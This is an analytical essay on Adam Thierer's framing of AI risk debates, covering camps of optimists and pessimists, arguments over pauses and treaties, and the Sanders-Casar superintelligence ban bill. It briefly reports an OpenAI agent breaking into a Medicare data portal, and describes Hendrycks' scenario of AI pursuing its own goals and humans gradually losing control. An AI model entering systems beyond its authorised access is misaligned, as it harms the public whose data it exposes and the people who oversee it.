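Eight entries follow under the heading of extreme rhetoric. Some fit it easily. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel said that "panic is necessary" and suggested vandalizing the headquarters of Microsoft and OpenAI. Others fit less well, such as the entry for Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, which quotes his argument that competition among AI systems will favour selfish ones. That argument may be wrong, but it is a causal one, and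 the quoted passage contains no apocalyptic imagery and proposes no policy.

Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors chose these entries as "some of the more notable examples" of writing about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or permanent ruin. They did not sample the debate, so the entries show that extreme rhetoric reached major newspapers, but not how common it is. One of their four signs of panic is wanting sweeping controls, but whether such controls are warranted is part of what is in dispute. By this test, even someone who favours them after weighing the drawbacks counts as panicked.

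The primer gives more detail about money and motives. It reports that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, had spent nearly half a billion dollars on preparing people to work against "rogue AI". It also reports that Vitalik Buterin gave $665.8 million in cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues distinguish "Panic-as-a-Business", which brings funding to safety groups, from "AI Panic Marketing", which makes a company's product seem powerful. An editor at *The Guardian* reported that worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as best-case ones.

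The 2013 article lists these causes as special interests and bad news. Its other causes apply poorly to AI critics. Nostalgia and a failure to understand the young do not explain the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the technology. Profit does not explain Hinton's warnings very well either, since he resigned from Google to speak freely about the risks.

The primer also cites interviews with early signatories of the pause letter, most of whom did not expect an apocalypse and cared more about present problems. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of belief in the extinction scenario. The interviews also suggest that many people signed for fairly moderate reasons, which makes "panic" a poor description of them.

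Its case about the effects on policy is weaker. The number of AI bills in American states rose from about 90 in mid-2023 to nearly 600 by April 2024, but a count of bills does not show what prompted them. The three authors acknowledge that most governments had not acted on the most extreme proposals and that some lawmakers were concerned about more mundane risks. Italy, for instance, blocked ChatGPT for a month in 2023 over privacy.

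### Four camps and a horseshoe

In July 2023, between the science-fiction essay and the primer, Thierer made a set of slides called *AI Worldviews*. The slides replace the two camps of pessimists with four camps that include optimists. The camps differ mainly on how much AI will change the world, especially if it reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match human abilities across all intellectual tasks.

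| | Hopeful | Sceptical or fearful |
|---|---|---|
| **AI realists** expect AI to advance but think society can shape it | Modernizers | Preservationists |
| **AI absolutists** expect AI to transform the world | Accelerationists, who expect abundance | Decelerationists, who expect catastrophe |

The absolutist camps are the accelerationists, who want development to go faster, and the decelerationists, who want to slow or stop it. Among the realists, modernizers welcome the change and want to manage it, while preservationists want to protect existing jobs, institutions or values from it. The 2010 essay had already quoted Atkinson's use of "modernizers" and "preservationists".

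Thierer arranges the camps in two ways. One is a straight line from accelerationist to decelerationist, with the realists in between. The other bends the line into a horseshoe, so that the two extremes nearly meet. Unlike the line, the horseshoe shows that both extremes expect AI to overturn everything, though they disagree about whether that will be wonderful or fatal. But it is misleading about policy, because one extreme wants the fewest restrictions and the other wants the most.

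The largest change since 2010 is that optimists are now divided. Thierer had already criticized utopians, including those who longed for the singularity, but he listed them in the same column as the other optimists. Utopians now have their own camp, so he can separate himself from them. Judging by his record, he is one of the modernizers.

The boundary between absolutists and realists is less clear than the table suggests. On his list of AI writings, Thierer calls AI "the most important technological revolution of our lifetimes" and says it will radically transform every area of public policy. An absolutist could make the same forecast, but Thierer is among the realists because he is confident that people will adapt and stay in charge. The grid therefore combines two questions, how much AI will change and how much control people will have over it.

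The Net Lovers are also missing from the four camps, none of which is defined by a fear that open systems will close. The dispute over openness nevertheless continued in AI. In an essay published the same month as the slides, Thierer asked whether AI policy would become a "war on open source", where "open source" refers to models that anyone can download and modify. In 2010 he had told Lessig and Zittrain not to treat openness as sacred. He now defended it, but against government, so his underlying position had not changed.

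### Two rival classifications

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) divide the same debate differently. In *The Stories We Govern By*, they distinguish three groups by the risks they emphasize, and analyse one text from each. MIRI's statement of the problem represents existential risk, a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen represents accelerationism, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critics of present harms such as surveillance, bias and exploited labour.

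*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts experts by what they expect to happen. Under the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds superintelligence can overpower everyone else. Under the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of it. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over many human tasks but leaves states and economies recognizable.

Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide halt, and Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded DAIR, make a useful test:

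| Classification | Yudkowsky | Gebru |
|---|---|---|
| Thierer's slides | Decelerationist | Preservationist |
| Oldenburg and Papyshev | Existential risk | Critical AI |
| Amadori and colleagues | Extinction | Replacement |

Amadori and colleagues name Yudkowsky as a clear example of their extinction doctrine. The other placements are inferences from the definitions and from the organizations the two founded. Yudkowsky fits easily into all three schemes, which suggests that Thierer's decelerationists are a real group, not only a hostile caricature.

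Gebru is harder to place. "Preservationist" fits her doubts about grand forecasts, but it implies that she wants to keep things as they are. DAIR wants to redistribute power, and it objects to AI partly because AI may preserve existing inequalities. The replacement doctrine fits her no better, since it groups her with Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who is optimistic about the technology. Only Oldenburg and Papyshev give critics of present harms their own category.

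Their findings also call into question the distinction between realists and absolutists. They conclude that all three texts are deterministic, because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. One text per group is thin evidence about whole movements, and "this will happen unless we act" is a conditional forecast rather than a belief in fate. But that reading is also a problem for Thierer's classification. Someone who campaigns for a global halt must believe that society can shape AI, and that belief is supposed to distinguish realists from absolutists.

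The slides offer only abundance or catastrophe, so they also leave out the dominance doctrine. Its clearest representative, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, shares the accelerationists' forecast that AI will transform the world, and much of their urgency. But his motive is security. He wants the United States and its allies to stay ahead, largely because he fears what a rival would do with AI.

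None of the people making these classifications is neutral. Amadori and colleagues work at ControlAI and Conjecture, organizations concerned with the dangers of superintelligence. The 2024 primer lists a proposal by one of them, Andrea Miotti, among its examples of radical regulation. Although they and Thierer are on opposite sides, both treat the expected scale of change as a basic division.

### The populist right

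By 2025 Thierer was also arguing with conservatives. He published *Can Trump Hold the Tech Right and Populist Right Together?* on 7 February 2025. *The Radicalism of the "Future for the Family" Technology Manifesto*, published ten days later, discusses a statement by conservatives who wanted technology to serve family life. Neither title names the old camps. "Tech Right" and "Populist Right" are parts of a political coalition, so these labels group critics by their political allies rather than by what they expect of AI.

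The older categories would still describe some of these critics. Those who worry about family and tradition resemble the Net Skeptics, and "preservationist" describes them better than it describes Gebru. But some conservatives fit more than one category. One of the primer's examples is Michael Cuenco, an editor at the journal *American Affairs*, who called for an indefinite ban on advanced AI across many industries to protect people's economic security. His reason is preservationist but his policy is decelerationist, so a critic's fears alone don't predict how much AI they would ban.

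## How the framework handles arguments about AI risk, 2023 to 2026

Thierer (2023) responded to people who expect catastrophe from AI in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, published a month before he sorted the AI debate into four camps. He asked whether worldwide controls on AI could work, and whether they might create a bigger existential risk than the one they address.

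### Killer robots, pauses and treaties

Despite his talk of technopanic, Thierer says autonomous weapons pose risks that are "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic in nature", and he accepts that governments may need some precautionary regulation to avoid them. He says much the same about pervasive automated policing with facial recognition. But he objects to loose use of the word "existential" and would keep it for threats to humanity's continued existence, because people who hear it applied to social media may stop listening when a real danger arises.

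The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that trial and error does not work for existential risks. Thierer replies that even if Bostrom is right, precaution is not automatically the right default. He cites Bostrom's own remark that stopping technological development would mean ending almost all invention everywhere. But that remark is about technology in general. Even if stopping all invention is impossible, governments might still be able to stop one kind of AI. Bostrom himself wanted to slow the most dangerous technologies with limited curbs and to speed up protective ones.

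Thierer's case against AI pauses and a global regulator is mostly about enforcement. He expects that no government will give up a capability while its rivals develop it. Russia, the United States, Britain, Australia and Israel all opposed a ban on killer robots, and more than thirty countries refused to sign the 1997 treaty against land mines. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly developed such weapons on a massive scale. He also thinks AI is harder to police than nuclear weapons, because uranium and centrifuges are scarce and have few uses, while data and computing power are easy to get and have many legitimate uses. Inspectors would have to monitor laboratories and computers worldwide, which he fears would lead to repression.

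Past cheating is a good reason not to assume that signatories will comply, but it does not show that agreements achieve nothing. Thierer himself reports that the number of nuclear weapons worldwide fell from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000, and he gives international efforts some of the credit. He cannot say how much, because the high cost of making nuclear weapons may also have contributed. He does not expect material costs to restrain AI in the same way.

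Thierer wants governments, companies and professional bodies to keep talking to each other, rather than hand the problem to a regulator. His model is the internet, where engineers set technical standards by "rough consensus" and revised them constantly. He would add informal norms, agreements among small groups of countries, narrow export controls and perhaps an equivalent of the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. He also thinks the United States should match whatever its adversaries can do. A hotline could help prevent a war that starts from a misunderstanding. Informal norms seem less likely to restrain governments that cheat on treaties, since a state that breaks a binding promise is unlikely to keep a voluntary one. Thierer could reply that norms impose little burden and can be revised quickly, while a country that honours a bad treaty may leave itself exposed.

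### The Brookings debate

Thierer went further that autumn in a Brookings Institution webinar with Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Gillian Hadfield, a lawyer and economist, held on 14 September and transcribed as *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). He said that proposals for licences, chip tracking, limits on open models and a single "AI island" for the most powerful systems threatened to become a war on computing. In his view, their supporters would replace a "very hypothetical existential risk" with a very real one, totalitarian control of technology.

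Totalitarian rule is not an existential risk under the definition Thierer gave in June, because people would survive it. It could qualify under the wider definition, which includes permanent ruin, but Thierer would then need to show that the controls would lead to worldwide, permanent tyranny. A surveillance system covering every laboratory on Earth might lead to that, but a licence for the largest models in one country is much less likely to.

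Thierer wanted existing federal agencies to police what AI systems do, not how companies design them, and he accepted some registration and transparency. He pointed out that the United States has 434 federal agencies with 2.2 million employees, and that several already regulate AI in medical devices, cars and drones. Hadfield agreed with much of this but thought the existing agencies were poorly equipped for systems that act on their own in markets and politics. She also worried that governments could not see what the companies were building, since no university laboratory could reproduce the largest models.

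Hendrycks described four sources of danger: deliberate misuse, accidents, competition between developers, and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. For the next few years, he was most concerned about misuse and competition. A company that slows down to make its system safer gives less scrupulous rivals an advantage, so they all cut corners they would prefer not to cut. His example was OpenAI, which began as a non-profit and later adopted a profit-making structure to raise capital. Some employees left in protest and founded Anthropic, which he said ended up behaving in much the same way. He also described a slower danger, in which businesses hand more and more decisions to AI because those that refuse lose to competitors that don't. Each step makes commercial sense, but people eventually have only nominal control, without anyone having planned it.

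Thierer and Hendrycks both argued that nobody will hold back unless everybody does. Thierer concluded that a pause would fail, while Hendrycks called for binding rules because competition weakens the voluntary restraint on which pragmatic optimism relies. Their disagreement therefore depends on whether anybody could enforce the rules.

Hendrycks thought computing power made this possible, because the most capable models need huge numbers of specialized chips and the United States has great influence over their supply. Ted Lieu, a congressman who spoke earlier in the webinar, said that training and running ChatGPT had taken about 25,000 expensive chips, and that very few companies or countries could manage it. Thierer countered with Falcon-180B, an open model from the United Arab Emirates with more than twice as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as Meta's Llama. Hendrycks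 answered that such models were not quite the state of the art, and that their spread was a reason to act while chips still gave governments some leverage. Thierer had the stronger case on models already released, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied, but Hendrycks was more convincing on new training runs at the largest scale.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

Thierer complained at Brookings that calls for a pause were too vague to mean anything. Three years later he had a specific proposal to criticize. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it would:

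- permanently ban systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment
- immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations
- keep the pause in force until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules
- require a charter from the department for any company that builds or sells advanced AI afterwards.

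People who break the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty" in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. They wrote the summary before they introduced the bill, and its definition of superintelligence was broader than the bill's, covering systems that merely match human performance across a wide range of tasks.

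In an R Street Institute analysis, Thierer and Thielman rightly call the pause "indeterminate". Congress could prolong it for years by withholding money from the department, and a president could do the same by leaving its posts empty. The pause would also apply to systems far less capable than superintelligence. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold of 10^25 operations to impose extra duties on developers, but it does not stop their work.

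Thierer and Thielman also make an economic argument, citing a projection from *The Wall Street Journal* that investors and companies will spend $10.3 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. This gives some idea of what a pause might cost but has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is. They then accuse Sanders of contradicting himself, because he had earlier proposed that the public should own half of the leading AI companies and share in the returns. A pause would shrink those returns, but a person can want the public to share in AI's profits and still give up some of them to avoid a disaster. Thierer and Thielman suggest that the real purpose of the bills may be government control, much as Thierer guessed in 2011 that the internet's critics were hiding a wish to return to the past.

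The bill's sponsors also object to elites. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that people cannot control. In 2010 Thierer objected to critics who wanted wise people in government to guide everybody else. Sanders raises the same objection to company executives, so both sides can appeal to distrust of a small group with too much power.

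Thierer's position is politically stronger for now. Cappelletti (2026) writes in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill faces long odds in a Republican Congress. Three weeks before the bill was introduced, all the members of the G20 endorsed principles that advise against new regulators specifically for AI, according to the news site Forkast. This fits Thierer's prediction that governments would refuse strict controls, but doesn't settle whether they are right to refuse.

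### Radiologists and the jobs that survived

In *AI and the jobs apocalypse that wasn’t*, published by the R Street Institute in July 2026, Thierer returned to his favourite kind of evidence, failed forecasts. He opens with alarming headlines about robots and unemployment, then reveals that they date from 2015 and 2016. He uses Jevons paradox and Moravec's paradox to explain why these forecasts failed. Jevons paradox is that when people learn to use something more efficiently, they often use more of it, because it gets cheaper. Cheaper services can thus raise demand for the workers who provide them. Moravec's paradox is that computers often struggle with things people find easy, such as handling objects, and do well at things people find hard, such as complex calculation.

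His best example is Hinton, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, American radiologists are in great demand and earn more than $500,000 a year on average. Hinton named a profession and a date, so this is a fair test of his forecast. The result is a good reason to distrust his timing, and perhaps his sense of how much of a job consists of the task a machine can do. It is much weaker evidence against his warnings of catastrophe, which rest on the separate argument that people may be unable to control systems more intelligent than themselves.

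The two paradoxes also support different conclusions. Jevons paradox is about adaptation, with people finding more to do as AI takes over existing work. Moravec's paradox is about the limits of AI, such as the clumsiness of machines, so it supports optimism about jobs only while those limits last.

The jobs article repeats the 2010 argument that pessimists' predictions fail and people adapt. The attack on the Sanders bill adds the old suspicion of people who want to be in charge. In 2010 Thierer asked readers to accept the internet largely because it did more good than harm, but his argument about enforcement does not depend on optimism. If China and Russia will not stop developing AI, that is true whether AI turns out to be wonderful or terrible, so a pessimist could agree with him even while fearing the outcome more.

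### What a clean record can prove

Thierer's appeal to failed alarms can be put as a calculation. Suppose somebody lists 50 past technologies, none of which caused a global catastrophe. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that an event will happen next time from how often it has happened before. If it happened *s* times in *n* trials, the estimate is

*(s + 1) / (n + 2)*

The rule assumes that every possible rate of catastrophe was equally likely before the first trial. With no catastrophes in 50 trials, the chance that the next technology causes one is 1/52, or about 1.9 per cent. That risk would be small for most ventures, but if the catastrophe were extinction, the expected loss would be about 150 million lives out of 8 billion.

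The result also depends heavily on how many technologies go on the list:

| Past technologies, none catastrophic | Estimate for the next one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4, or 25% |
| 50 | 1/52, or 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 1/1,002, or 0.1% |

Thierer's best reply is to add more technologies to the list. People have invented thousands, many of them frightening at first, and he could say that anyone who considers AI different should have to prove it. But every line of the table depends on AI resembling the technologies already counted, which is the point in dispute. Bicycles and telephones are weak evidence about a machine that might make its own plans. Someone who thinks only nuclear weapons and engineered germs are comparable has two cases, and a 25 per cent estimate from two cases mostly reflects a lack of evidence.

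Extinction raises a further difficulty, because nobody would survive to record it. If each of 50 technologies had carried a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, humanity would have had about a 0.5 per cent chance of surviving them all. Yet any survivors would look back on the same clean record as people in a world where the technologies were harmless. Thierer could answer that disasters vary in size, so if new technologies often came close to ending civilization, history should contain many catastrophes that killed a large part of humanity but left survivors to record them. The scarcity of such catastrophes is evidence in his favour, at least for dangers that build up gradually.

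Thierer's examples are also selective. A fair count of past alarms would include those about asbestos and leaded petrol, where the critics were right. It should also allow for Lessig's point that people sometimes prevent what they were warned about.

### Mistakes that people survive

Trial and error works only if people survive their mistakes and can learn from them. Thierer concedes this by making exceptions for uranium and killer robots, but he has not explained why a superintelligent system, if anyone can build one, should be treated like an ordinary tool such as a hammer.

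Thierer has a good reply, which is that serious failures rarely happen without smaller ones first. Engineers learn from the smaller failures, and a ban on experiments would leave them knowing less when a dangerous system arrived from somewhere else. At Brookings he described this as faith that humanity can "muddle through", and he argued that AI had received more study before coming into wide use than any earlier technology.

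An incident in Australia partly supports Thierer. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor, and people could survive and correct the mistake. But the government did not hear about it until September, and the prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable". People cannot learn from errors that companies don't disclose, so Thierer's own method needs disclosure, and perhaps a law that requires it.

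Other evidence suggests that some fears go beyond the evidence for them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt core biology tasks in a real laboratory, and gave some of them help from AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed the tasks. This counts against the claim that those models could turn an untrained person into a capable biologist. It doesn't show what newer models can do, or how much they might help someone with training.

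Trial and error would work worst against the slow loss of control that Hendrycks described. Each step in that process looks like a success to the company taking it, so no one sees a failure that would prompt them to stop.

### Builders who are afraid

Thierer's labels for his opponents, from "technophobe" to "authoritarian", describe their attitudes without addressing their arguments. He could fairly reply that most people cannot judge the technical case themselves, so they have to decide whom to believe, and it matters who has been wrong before and who gains from alarm. But the same scrutiny applies equally to the companies that sell AI and to think tanks that have opposed regulation for decades. Doubts about a source are also a reason to give its warning less weight, but the warning still needs an answer.

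The people who worry most about AI fit neither of Thierer's 2010 camps. Net Skeptics doubted that the internet improved life, but many of these people expect enormous benefits from AI and work on it themselves. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for his research on deep learning, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build safer AI. He objects to how the leading companies proceed, and in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he urged their safety-minded staff to quit. Some current staff endorsed the Sanders bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI, who said in a supporting statement quoted by Cappelletti that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

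Such people resemble the Net Lovers in that they value a technology and fear for its future. But Lessig and Zittrain feared that companies would lock the internet down, while Bengio and Cerón Uribe fear that nobody will be able to control AI. Some who share that fear want more closed systems. Lieu, for example, questioned whether companies should release powerful models whose safeguards users can easily remove.

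In *What the AI debate is really about*, the journalist Yglesias (2024) argues that the word "doomer" has the same defect as the old labels. He writes that few people who raise safety concerns say humanity is doomed. They say that a powerful technology could be disastrous if developers take no care, and nobody calls people who want to regulate power stations "electricity doomers". The label does fit some people, such as Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who also backed the Sanders bill and who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome on the present course.

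Yglesias thinks most of the so-called optimists are really sceptics about superintelligence, who regard AI as one more product of the technology industry and repeat the arguments they had about social media or cryptocurrency. He gives no survey evidence for this impression. Thierer partly fits the description. He told the Brookings audience to stop worrying about things "pulled from the pages of sci-fi novels", and he relies on Moravec's paradox to explain why jobs survive. Yet he also calls AI the most important technological revolution of our lifetimes. If he doubts that machines will ever surpass people in most kinds of thinking, that doubt supports his policies better than the history of failed alarms does, but he would need to defend it against Bengio and Hinton on technical grounds. In the 2023 study he mainly argued that controls would fail, and said much less about whether such machines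 are coming.
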